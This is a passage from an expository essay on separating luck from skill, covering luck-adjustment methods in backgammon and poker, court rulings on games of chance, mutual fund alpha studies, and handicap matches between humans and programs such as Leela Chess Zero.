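In *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill* (2000), Zare applied this to a game between two programs, Jellyfish and Snowie. Jellyfish opened with a 5 and a 2, which raised its equity from 0 to 0.012, so its luck was +0.012. Before Snowie's reply, Jellyfish's equity averaged 0.010 over all the rolls Snowie might make. Snowie rolled a 6 and a 3, which left Jellyfish's equity at 0.057. This roll therefore added 0.047 to Jellyfish's luck, for a total of +0.059 over the two rolls.

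Jellyfish went on to win, helped by a double six near the end that was worth +0.481. Zare gives its total luck as +0.865, which leaves +0.135 for skill. After correcting two entries with the wrong sign, the rolls in his list add up to about +0.71, which would leave +0.29. On either figure, luck contributed most of the win. A single adjusted score is still noisy, though. When Snowie's strongest setting checked the moves directly, it rated Snowie's play slightly better than Jellyfish's.

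Such direct checks have their own bias, because a program favors play that resembles its own. Zare's method avoids this by measuring each roll against the average of all possible rolls. Suppose a program values a position at +0.2, but estimates that half of the possible rolls would make it worth +1 and the other half −1. Measured from +0.2, the luck would be +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2, so the player would appear unlucky over time. Measured from the average of the rolls, which is 0, the luck would be +1 or −1, which averages zero. This average stays at zero even if the program's estimates are wrong, although wrong estimates leave more noise in the adjusted score.

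To show how much this adjustment could reduce the number of matches needed, Zare imagines a program that should win 60% of its one-point matches against him. It should win 15 out of 25 matches, but there is about a 15% chance that it will win 12 or fewer and a 15% chance that it will win 18 or more. Under assumptions he considers plausible, the adjusted score would be equivalent to between 14 and 16 wins 88% of the time. Unadjusted scores would need more than ten times as many matches to be this accurate. Backgammon programs now routinely do similar calculations. GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* marks any roll that gains more than 0.6 as "very lucky", and jokingly labels a player whose luck averages more than 0.10 per move a cheater.

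If neither player makes an error, the equation gives a net skill of zero, and the winner's luck is exactly +1. The dice alone would therefore decide every game between two perfect players, which is a simple case of the paradox of skill. Someone who plays 0.2 better than her opponent still needs +0.8 of luck to win, though she will get it 60% of the time.

Adjusting results for luck is harder in poker than in backgammon because players hide their cards and good players deliberately randomise their decisions. The adjustment is also more necessary in poker. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

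Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method for such matches. It builds on an earlier one, MIVAT, that corrects for the cards in the same way that Zare corrects for the dice. AIVAT also corrects for a program's own random choices. Since the researchers know the program's strategy, they know the probability of each choice and can treat it as another roll of the dice. The correction is

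average estimated value of all the possible choices − estimated value of the actual choice

Suppose a program bets a quarter of the time, with an estimated value of 6 chips, and otherwise checks, with an estimated value of 2. The average is 3. The method subtracts 3 chips from the program's result when it bets and adds 1 when it checks. These corrections would average zero whatever the estimates were.

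Finally, the researchers can use the program's hidden cards to learn about many hands from one observed hand. The opponent can't see these cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. The researchers can therefore consider every hand the program might have held, work out how likely it was to make the same bets with each, and average the results.

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands that a program played against itself. The number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance, so cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces the number of hands to about a ninth.

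| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correcting for cards (MIVAT) | 21.3 | 67% |
| MIVAT plus averaging over hidden hands | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

On these figures, about 8,000 hands would have been as informative as Claudico's 80,000. Correcting for the cards alone removes a third of the variance, far more than Cloud and Laber's 2%. The programs and players differed, but much of the discrepancy is probably because the value MIVAT gives each card depends on the situation, including the size of the pot.

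AIVAT works best when its estimates of value match the players' strategies. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research, it cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both sides used the strategy behind the estimates. Against an opponent who called and raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%. AIVAT also requires the strategy of at least one player. People can't state the exact probabilities behind their choices, so in a match between two people, AIVAT can correct only for the cards.

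The guarantee that corrections average zero also fails if someone chooses the estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this with 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and human professionals. By adjusting the estimates to minimise the variance, they made all 14 players appear to win about two big blinds per hand. The players cannot all have won, since one player's gain is another's loss, and players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand immense. With other adjustments, they could make the same player look like a certain winner or a certain loser. They conclude that researchers must fix the estimates before looking at the data.

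They did not dispute the original finding that Pluribus lost chips overall but came out ahead of the professionals after the luck adjustment. They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, at the risk of introducing some bias.

### Skill and chance in court

These measures matter outside research because many countries restrict games of chance more tightly than games of skill. American state courts commonly ask whether chance or skill dominates a game. According to Levitt and Miles, the courts have generally decided this for poker without statistical evidence. In 1906 a Louisiana court declared it common knowledge that draw poker was gambling. In another American case, listed in *Backgammon Articles*, a promoter defended his right to hold a tournament, and the judge ruled that backgammon was a game of skill.

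German law treats poker as a game of chance and skat as a game of skill, a distinction that goes back to a 1906 court decision. The Heidelberg economists' ratings do not support this distinction, since both games fell on the same side of their benchmark. Gaming companies also have an interest in such findings. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) finds that experience brings a significant advantage in rummy, using data from an online gaming company.

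Statistics can't settle the legal question until the law specifies how much play to consider, and Potter van Loon and colleagues found no legislator who had done so.

The meaning of "more than half" is also unclear. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and the better player always wins the others. She wins 75% of the time, which Potter van Loon and colleagues define as equal skill and luck. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, her average result is 0.5, and skill explains only 0.5², or 25%, of the variance. For skill to explain half of it, she would have to win about 85% of the time. In the comparison between the best and worst 1% of online players, reaching that rate would take roughly 3,600 hands instead of 1,500.

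## Measuring luck and skill in investing

Skill is harder to measure in investing than in online poker, partly because there is less data. An online poker player can play thousands of hands in a month, while a mutual fund, which pools many people's money and invests it for them, reports one return a month. The average fund in the main study below had only about nine years of returns. A fund can also earn more than the stock market just by taking more risk, so a high return doesn't necessarily show skill.

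### Alpha and how long it takes to show

A fund can raise its average return by borrowing money to invest or by buying stocks that swing more than the market does. As Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out, neither requires any skill, because investors could borrow and buy an index fund themselves. (An index fund holds all the stocks in a market index and makes no attempt to pick winners.) Economists therefore compare each fund with a passive mixture of investments that carries similar risks:

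fund's return − safe interest rate = α + b × (market return − safe interest rate) + other passive returns + noise

The number b measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. The other passive returns usually account for the fund's preference for small companies or cheap stocks. Alpha (α) is the average return that remains. Gross alpha is measured before the fund's fees and net alpha after them.

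If the noise in one year's return has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in an average over T years has a standard deviation of σ/√T. Cochrane uses this formula to work out how far apart luck alone would put a group of funds. Dividing alpha by it gives the t-statistic:

t = √T × α/σ

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a fund with no alpha would reach by luck about 2.3% of the time. Suppose a manager has a true alpha of 2% a year and yearly noise of 6%. The expected t-statistic after T years is (2/6)√T, which reaches 2 after 36 years. At that point the manager has a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck can push the estimate either way, and it would take 81 years to raise that chance to 84%.

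Most managers would need longer. The ratio α/σ, which is a third in this example, is close to what investors call the information ratio. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) rates a long-term ratio of 0.10 as good and 0.50 as excellent. By this standard, a good manager would need 400 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and an excellent one would need 16. Lowering the standard of proof doesn't help much, because with thousands of funds, many would pass by luck. Even with the threshold at 2, about 70 of 3,000 funds with no alpha would reach it.

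Luck therefore accounts for a large share of the differences between funds in a single year. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes a study by the economist Cornell of 1,034 funds that all bought the same kind of stock, large companies at low prices. About 92% of the variation in their yearly performance was noise. By Tango's shortcut for baseball, skill and luck would contribute equally to the funds' results after about 11.5 years.

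### A world without skill

Because one fund's record provides so little evidence about skill, Fama and French looked at 3,156 American funds together in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They asked whether the best and worst records were more extreme than luck alone would produce.

Fama and French first estimated each fund's alpha from its returns between January 1984 and September 2006. They then subtracted this alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns, which kept its ups and downs but made its true alpha zero. Next, they drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from the months drawn, so any alpha that appeared was due to luck. They used the same months for every fund because funds with similar stocks tend to have good and bad luck together. After 10,000 such runs, they knew what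 the whole ranking would look like if every fund's true alpha were zero.

The table compares t-statistics at several ranks. A fund at the 95th percentile did better than 95% of the others.

| Percentile | Luck alone | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
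| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the real funds did worse than the zero-alpha funds at almost every rank. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their lifetimes, yet in about 92% of the runs the zero-alpha fund at that rank looked even better. Only about the top 3% of real funds did as well as the zero-alpha funds at the same ranks. This group probably includes both skilled managers and poor ones who were very lucky, and nobody can tell them apart. Fama and French therefore expect an investor who bought all of these top funds to do about as well as one who bought a cheap index fund.

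Before fees, both ends of the real ranking were more extreme than luck alone would make them, so some managers were better than others. To estimate how much better, Fama and French repeated the simulation but gave each fund a true alpha, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year reproduced the real ranking best, and anything from 0.75% to 1.75% was plausible. If the standard deviation is 1.25%, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in forty has more than 2.5%. Among funds with more than $250 million, the top of the ranking fits a smaller standard deviation, about 0.75%.

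The typical error in one fund's estimated alpha was 3.4% a year. Luck therefore accounted for roughly 3.4²/(3.4² + 1.25²), or 88%, of the variance in estimated alphas, leaving a shrinkage factor of 12%. A fund that had beaten its benchmark by 5% a year before fees could be expected to beat it by only about 0.6% a year in future, which is less than the average fee of about 1%.

Cornell's figure would imply a luck share of only about 55% after nine years. Very short records raise Fama and French's average error, which explains some of the difference. Cornell's comparison may also have counted lasting differences in fees as skill, whereas Fama and French added fees back to returns.

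The simulation has a flaw that makes skill harder to find. A fund with 24 months of returns might appear in only 12 of the months drawn, and t-statistics based on so few months are often extreme. Other funds appear in too many months, but this doesn't offset the error, because going from 24 months to 36 hardly changes the distribution of t-statistics. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the simulation therefore overstates how well funds can do by luck, so the test can miss funds with large true alphas.

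An earlier simulation, published by Robert Kosowski and three colleagues in 2006, drew the months separately for each fund and found that many funds had skill. Harvey and Liu showed that this method makes the opposite error, often finding skill when every fund has an alpha of zero. Their corrected tests gave results between those of the two methods. For British funds, the choice of method mattered less. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) reports that, even before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under Kosowski's method and all of them failed under Fama and French's.

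### Counting the lucky funds

Fama and French estimated how much skill varies among funds. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, instead tried to count how many funds have a positive, zero or negative alpha after fees. They called these funds skilled, zero-alpha and unskilled respectively, although a zero-alpha manager must have enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

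Their method uses p-values to estimate how many funds have zero alpha. A fund's p-value is the chance that a zero-alpha fund would get a result at least as far from zero as that fund's. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds with a large true alpha lie close to 0. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 should therefore belong to zero-alpha funds, and they should make up about half of those funds' p-values. If 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5, there should be about 750 zero-alpha funds.

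The next step is to subtract the funds that passed by luck. If 5% of zero-alpha funds pass the threshold by luck, about 38 of 750 such funds would pass. If 56 funds pass in total, about 18 of them are skilled.

The method classed 75.4% of 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006 as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled. The skilled share was too small to distinguish from zero, but before fees it was 9.6%.

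The method counts high p-values as evidence of zero alpha, so it goes wrong if funds with a real alpha often have them. The manager with an alpha of 2% and noise of 6% has an expected t-statistic of only 1 after nine years, and therefore about a 32% chance of a p-value above 0.5, compared with 50% for a manager with no alpha. In simulations, *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found that the method misclassified 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha. Statisticians say that such a test lacks power. Adding more funds doesn't help, since each record is still as noisy, and even 200 years of data might not be enough.

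They also found a contradiction in the original results. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after fees of about 1%, at least 75% must have a positive alpha before fees, but the method's estimate is about 10%.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2019) replied, in a paper with the same title as the criticism, that more reasonable assumptions and data up to 2018 reduce the misclassification rate from 65% to 32%. Even at that rate, the method misses nearly a third of the funds whose managers beat or trail the market by 2% a year. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, also concluded that current methods lack the power to detect good managers. *Mutual Funds Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias* presents a newer method that gains power by using other facts about each fund as well as its returns.

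The 0.6% is therefore better read as the share of funds the method could identify as skilled than as the share that were skilled. Fama and French's approach is less exposed to this problem because it estimates how widely skill varies across thousands of funds, which can be done even when the records are too noisy to identify the skilled managers.

### Skill measured in dollars

Another objection is that alpha would be the wrong measure of skill even without noise. In 2004 the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued that investors move their money to good managers, who then find it harder to earn high returns. A manager may know of a few underpriced stocks, but buying more of them pushes up their prices. Investors keep adding money until they gain nothing by adding more. Net alpha is then zero, however good the manager is.

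Suppose a manager earns 4% above the benchmark on the first dollar, and each extra $100 million lowers the return on the whole amount by one percentage point. The most profitable amount to invest this way is $200 million, which beats the benchmark by 2%, or $4 million a year. If the fund charges 1%, investors will add money until it reaches $400 million, and the manager will put the other $200 million in an index. The fund's gross alpha is then $4 million on $400 million, or 1%, which all goes to the fee.

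If a second manager's returns fall only half as fast, she can invest $400 million at 2% and make $8 million a year. At the same fee, her fund will grow to $800 million, so its gross alpha is also 1%, even though she takes twice as much money from the market as her rival.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, multiply a fund's gross alpha by its size to get what they call value added. Their best example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he had a gross alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, his gross alpha was only 0.2% a month, but the fund's assets grew to more than $10 billion, so his value added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

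Across nearly 6,000 funds from 1977 to 2011, the average value added was $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars. But the median fund lost $20,000 a month and only 43% of funds added value, while the fund at the 99th percentile added $7.8 million a month. This average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer, and without the weighting it is about half as large.

A huge fund can make an enormous dollar gain in one lucky year, so persistence is better evidence of skill. Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by their past value added relative to how much it had varied, then followed them for three to ten years. The top tenth went on to add about $2 million a month on average, and beat the bottom tenth more often than expected by chance at almost every horizon. The total fees a fund collected predicted its later value added even better than its past value added did, which suggests that investors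 can recognise good managers.

About half of the average value added came from spreading investors' money cheaply over many stocks rather than from picking stocks or timing purchases. Value added still persisted when Berk and van Binsbergen removed this part, so the persistence did not come only from diversification, which a large fund could provide year after year without any insight into the market.

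Berk and Green's main prediction was that the money in active funds would earn the same as the benchmarks after fees. Fama and French had already rejected this, because in their data it earned between 0.8% and 1.0% a year less. Much of the disagreement is about the benchmarks. Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with the index funds that Vanguard offered at the time, and found an average net alpha close to zero. They object that Fama and French's benchmarks ignore trading costs and include strategies that ordinary investors couldn't buy as index funds until the 1990s.

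The two sides also disagree about who loses when a fund beats the market. Before costs, active investors as a whole must earn the market return, because together with passive investors they own the market. Fama and French conclude that investors can't all have found managers with a positive gross alpha. Berk and van Binsbergen answer that mutual funds could beat the market as a group at the expense of individuals who trade badly. Passive investors can lose a little too, since they have to trade with other investors when they buy or sell.

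On either account, the average client gains nothing from choosing an active fund. But Berk and van Binsbergen weaken one common argument for luck, that skill must be rare because high alphas don't last. An alpha can shrink because a fund has grown, even if its manager is as skilled as before.

### Has the paradox reached the stock market?

Mauboussin told Institutional Investor in 2020 that luck was becoming more important in investing as the available alpha shrank (Idzelis, 2020, *The ‘Paradox of Skill’ Adds to Active Management Woes*). The usual evidence is that funds' results have moved closer together. A graph in Swedroe's *Why Alpha’s Getting More Elusive* shows the standard deviation of large American funds' excess returns declining over five decades. Swedroe links the decline to investment writer Charles Ellis's view that today's managers have better training, tools and information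 than their predecessors.

The narrowing spread of results is weaker evidence of converging skill than it looks, because most of the spread was probably luck to begin with. If luck accounts for 92% of the variance, removing every difference in skill would reduce the standard deviation by only 4%. Converging skill could halve the standard deviation on its own only if skill accounted for at least three-quarters of the variance at the start. A large fall in the standard deviation therefore suggests that the noise has shrunk too.

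One explanation is that managers have become more cautious. Enterprising Investor (2020), a CFA Institute blog, cites Morningstar figures showing that large-company funds have stayed closer to their benchmarks since 2003. They may be "closet indexing", or charging for active management while mostly copying an index. The blog suggests that both this and fiercer competition are responsible. But moving half of a fund's money into an index halves both its alpha and its noise, so the luck share before fees stays the same.

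Stocks themselves have also moved more alike. Mauboussin and Callahan measure this by splitting the 1,000 largest American stocks into halves by return and comparing the average return of each half. In 2019 the better half returned 52.2% and the worse half 8.5%, a gap of 43.7 points. In years when the gap is small, even excellent stock picks can't beat the index by much. They show that funds' alphas vary more when the gap is wider.

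A better test would measure skill itself. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014) estimated how well each fund would have performed if the industry's size had not reduced its returns. By this measure, managers became more skilled over time, but their performance didn't improve because the industry also grew. More funds were competing for the same mispriced stocks, and a typical fund's results got worse as it aged. It was less clear whether a fund's own growth hurt its performance, because the estimates that avoided statistical bias were not significant.

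This resembles the paradox of skill because managers got better without gaining an advantage over one another. But it shows only that average skill rose, not that managers became more alike. The rise in skill is also inferred from the fact that performance hardly changed while the industry grew. If the researchers overestimated how much growth hurt performance, they overestimated the improvement in skill by a similar amount.

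At least three changes could have made it harder for a good manager to stand out: rivals may have become more equal, the industry may have outgrown the available opportunities, or weak traders may have left the market. Each change should affect the ranking of funds differently. If managers had only become more alike, the best and worst funds should both have moved towards the middle, as the best and worst batting averages did.

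In Barras and colleagues' figures, funds seem to have become worse overall rather than closer together in skill. Between 1990 and 2006, the share of skilled funds fell from 14.4% to 0.6%, while the share of unskilled funds rose from 9.2% to 24.0%. The two together made up about 24% of funds at both dates. The method's low statistical power can't easily explain this shift, because it should hide skilled and unskilled funds alike. Higher fees can't fully explain it either, since the share of skilled managers also fell substantially when returns were measured before fees. *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill* cites a similar decline found by Mike Sebastian and Sudhakar Attaluri, from about 20% skilled managers in 1993 to 1.6% in 2011. The unskilled share in their study was 16% in 2011, still within its earlier range.

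If the industry had outgrown its opportunities, we would expect a general decline. Pástor and colleagues also found that the industry's growth hurt funds more if they traded often or held the stocks of small companies, whose prices move most when many investors buy at once. This pattern supports the industry's size as a cause, because competition among equally skilled managers alone wouldn't obviously produce it.

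The departure of weak traders would also push the ranking down, since professionals would have fewer people to win from. Testing this explanation would require records of what everyone else gained and lost, as well as fund returns. Fama and French found that active funds as a group earned almost exactly the market return before fees from 1984 to 2006, so there is little sign that they were winning much from outsiders. But an average over 23 years could hide an early gain that had disappeared by the end.

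Fama and French also suggest that the best managers may have left for better-paid work at hedge funds, or that many mediocre managers may have joined the industry. Either change would have lowered average skill, but Pástor and colleagues found that it rose. On present evidence, the industry's growth explains the missing alpha better than converging skill does. The paradox of skill may still apply to the stock market, but these studies don't establish that managers' skill has converged.

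### Choosing weaker opponents

Mauboussin advises investors to choose their game as carefully as they play it, because relative skill decides who profits from a trade. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, he considers a game attractive when participants vary widely in skill, because the more skilled can then profit from the less skilled. Mauboussin and Callahan add that it is easier to win when losers are easy to find.

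Some funds seem to have responded to growing competition in the American market by investing abroad. Berk and van Binsbergen report that funds holding only American stocks managed 45% of the industry's money in 1977 and 23% in 2011, and that funds with more of their money abroad tended to have more skill by their measure. They consider both facts consistent with this response to competition, although skilled managers may simply be more willing to invest abroad.

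A wide gap between the best and worst funds doesn't by itself identify a good market. Mauboussin and Callahan show that this gap is larger in markets where returns vary more, but these markets have more luck as well as more room for skill. A good manager can still earn more for clients in them because fees don't grow with the opportunities. If a manager's gross alpha doubles from 1.5% to 3% and the fee stays at 1%, the client's gain rises from 0.5% to 2%, even if the noise has doubled too.

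An investor with only a small advantage can also use it more often. Richard Grinold, a researcher at Barclays Global Investors, expressed this in the late 1980s as

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets)

This is the same √n that favours the better player in a long match. After a million bets on red at roulette, a casino's 2.7% advantage gives it an expected profit 27 times as large as the noise. Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund may be the most successful hedge fund ever, works in a similar way. Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician who helped develop its methods, said that someone who trades a lot needs to be right only 51% of the time.

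Frequent trading also shortens the wait for evidence of skill. The manager who needed 36 years would need about four months if she made a hundred times as many bets each year, provided the bets were independent and of the same quality.

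## What superhuman programs gain in games

A fund manager with a real advantage may need decades to prove it. Games show more clearly what a large advantage is worth, because programs now outplay the best people at chess, Go, backgammon and poker. Their winning margins differ greatly among these games, and luck from dice and cards accounts for only part of the difference.

### How far the ceiling is above the best people

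A game's skill ceiling is the best result that any player could expect. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since any careful adult can force a draw and a supercomputer can do no better. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had played Marion Tinsley, proved with his team that checkers also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

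The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) counts the levels of skill in a game using a chain of players like the one in *Characteristics of Games*. The chain runs from the best player in the world down to an absolute beginner, and each player beats the next 75% of the time, rather than the 60% used in that book. The number of steps is the game's complexity number. Chess has a complexity number of 14, because human ratings run from roughly zero to 2,800 Elo points and each step is about 200. The article puts Go at 40, Scrabble at 10, and backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em at 8. The figure for Go is little more than a guess, because the writer had no real experience of the game.

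Checkers and hold'em both score 8, although checkers has no dice and hold'em involves a great deal of chance. A low score can mean that luck keeps unequal players close together, or that the game has a limited amount of skill to learn. The score also depends on the length of the contest. The 8 for backgammon refers to 25-point matches, which last about as long as a tournament chess game. Under the backgammon server's formula, a rating gap counts for only a fifth as much in a one-point match, so the same players would span fewer than two steps.

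These numbers stop at the best human. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from a University at Buffalo computer science seminar, extends the chess scale upwards. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% against an opponent is about 190 points weaker. So if Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs, can score at least 25% against every possible opponent, for instance by drawing half of its games and losing the rest, then nobody can ever be more than about 200 points better. That would put the ceiling on chess ratings in the 3,800s.

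The premise is plausible but unproven. It also requires Stockfish to vary its moves a little, because an opponent who could predict them exactly could steer the game into positions it plays badly. The notes therefore give a range of 3,500 to 4,000 for the rating of perfect play.

The best human chess players have ratings of around 2,850. A ceiling of 3,800 leaves about 950 points above them, or nearly five steps on top of the 14 between a beginner and the world champion. This figure is approximate because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so their scale may not match the human one.

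### Chess with a piece missing

A lead of 950 points is hard to measure in ordinary games. The Elo formula gives a program 99% of the points against an opponent 800 points weaker and 99.9% against one 1,200 points weaker. A player who loses all ten games of a match has almost no way to tell which of these gaps he faced. When two programs play each other, draws make the gap hard to see. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, so when both sides rarely make a decisive mistake, the better one has few chances to win.

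Handicap games avoid both problems. At "knight odds", the stronger player starts without a knight, which brings the score back towards 50%, where a difference in skill is easy to see. Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project, an open-source neural-network program, have trained versions of it for such games. The table shows some of these versions' results. Blitz gives each player about three minutes for the whole game plus a second or two per move, while classical games can last for hours.

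| Leela gives up | Opponent | Speed | Points, Leela–human | Leela's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5–4.5 | 44% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 | 75% |
| Rook | Club and master players, Jerusalem | Classical | 22–9 | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 | 41% |

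Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he expected the extra rook to help him more than it did. His scores put him about 340 Elo points behind Leela at knight odds and 130 behind at rook odds, so giving up a rook reduced Leela's advantage by roughly 200 points more than giving up a knight. The conditions differed, though, since Leela had a faster computer in the rook match and Nakamura moved first in eight of its 14 games. He also drew a match at queen odds, played at an even faster speed.

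The fullest test at classical speed took place in November 2025, when 19 strong players faced Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that there was prize money for wins and draws, and that the setting ruled out secret computer help. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

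In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2,321, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score. The strongest programs are rated in the 3,600s when they start with all their pieces, so the missing rook and the fast play together lowered Leela's rating by roughly 1,300 points. Leela still played at the level of a master. Its performance rating may be a little low, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

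Thinking time mattered almost as much as material. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with the same handicap, Leela's performance rating was 2,909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero estimates that human play usually differs by about 500 points between these speeds. More time also seems to have helped the human players at knight odds. Benjamin, who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov (Naphth, 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*), won two games of his classical match, lost one and drew five (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Nakamura, a stronger player, scored only two points out of 16 in blitz.

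In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to win a run of 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela took more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong eventually won 20–14 after a losing first day, and the runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often couldn't win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. The project then began a second challenge, in which Leela gave up both knights.

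In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because people overlook simple things when they hurry. Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these matches, agreed that Leela's performance ratings would fall by several hundred points in slow games. Another forum member argued that a program that starts so far behind can't win, or even draw, unless its opponent blunders.

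That is true, but a strong program can make blunders more likely. Leela keeps pieces on the board and the position complicated until its opponent misses something. Lichess measures accuracy by how closely a player's moves match a strong program's. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97% won at rook odds, and some people with more than 90% lost. How often a player blunders in difficult positions is part of his skill, though the timing of any one blunder is largely luck.

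Casual online games are weaker evidence than these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while those who lose keep trying at the same one, and because many people copy Leela's fast pace.

### How much material offsets a difference in skill

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested handicaps as the weaker player. titotal is rated about 1,100 and Stockfish 14 about 3,549, so the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it lost only once in about 50 games.

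Players usually value a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, which adds up to 39 for a full set. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but titotal won about 2% of games when Stockfish played without a rook and about 50% when it played without two bishops. The second figure comes from four games, too few to trust it, but the direction is clear enough. titotal explains that a rook starts in the corner, where it is little use until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back some of the deficit.

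Against the queenless Stockfish, titotal exchanged pieces whenever possible. The human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops have been exchanged, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and the program has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Leela's odds versions avoid such exchanges when they can.

An ordinary chess program chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down, it rates every plan as hopeless. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to random play in rock-paper-scissors, which is safe but wins nothing extra from a person who plays rock too often. The versions of Leela that give odds instead choose moves that human players are likely to answer badly.

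In the thread that Whittington joined, Kaufman estimated that players below master level generally can't win a blitz match against Leela even with an extra queen. titotal, a far weaker player, easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen, though probably with more time to think. The handicap that cancels out a difference in skill therefore depends on the time available and on whether the stronger side has learnt how the weaker side goes wrong, as well as on the two ratings.

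The value of a handicap also depends on how well the weaker player can use the extra material. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to an 1,800-rated student and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. titotal concluded that some disadvantage will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome. Leela's results are compatible with that, since even its best versions lose to Xiong when the handicap is large enough, but they show that the limit is much higher than Stockfish's games suggested.

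### Near-perfect backgammon players still lose

Backgammon allows a more direct measurement of headroom, because a program can compare every decision with the best one it can find. The standard measure is the error rate, or Performance Rating, which the *eXtreme Gammon* page on Kris Yotam's wiki defines as the average equity lost per non-obvious decision, multiplied by 500. A player with an error rate of 2.5 loses an average of 0.005 equity per decision, while a beginner's rate is about 22 to 30.

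Backgammon Galaxy's *UBC2026 Final* (2026) lists the lowest error rates players have achieved at a single event in the Ultimate Backgammon Championship. Masayuki Mochizuki set the record, 2.11, in 2021. In the 2025 final, Zdenek Zizka averaged 2.72 and Thomas Myhr 2.78. A list of best events makes players look slightly better than they are, because error rates vary widely with the difficulty of the decisions (Madsen, 2025, *Confidence intervals for PR*). But Mochizuki also averaged below 2.25 over the long run of play required for a title in 2019, according to *Masayuki Mochizuki* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

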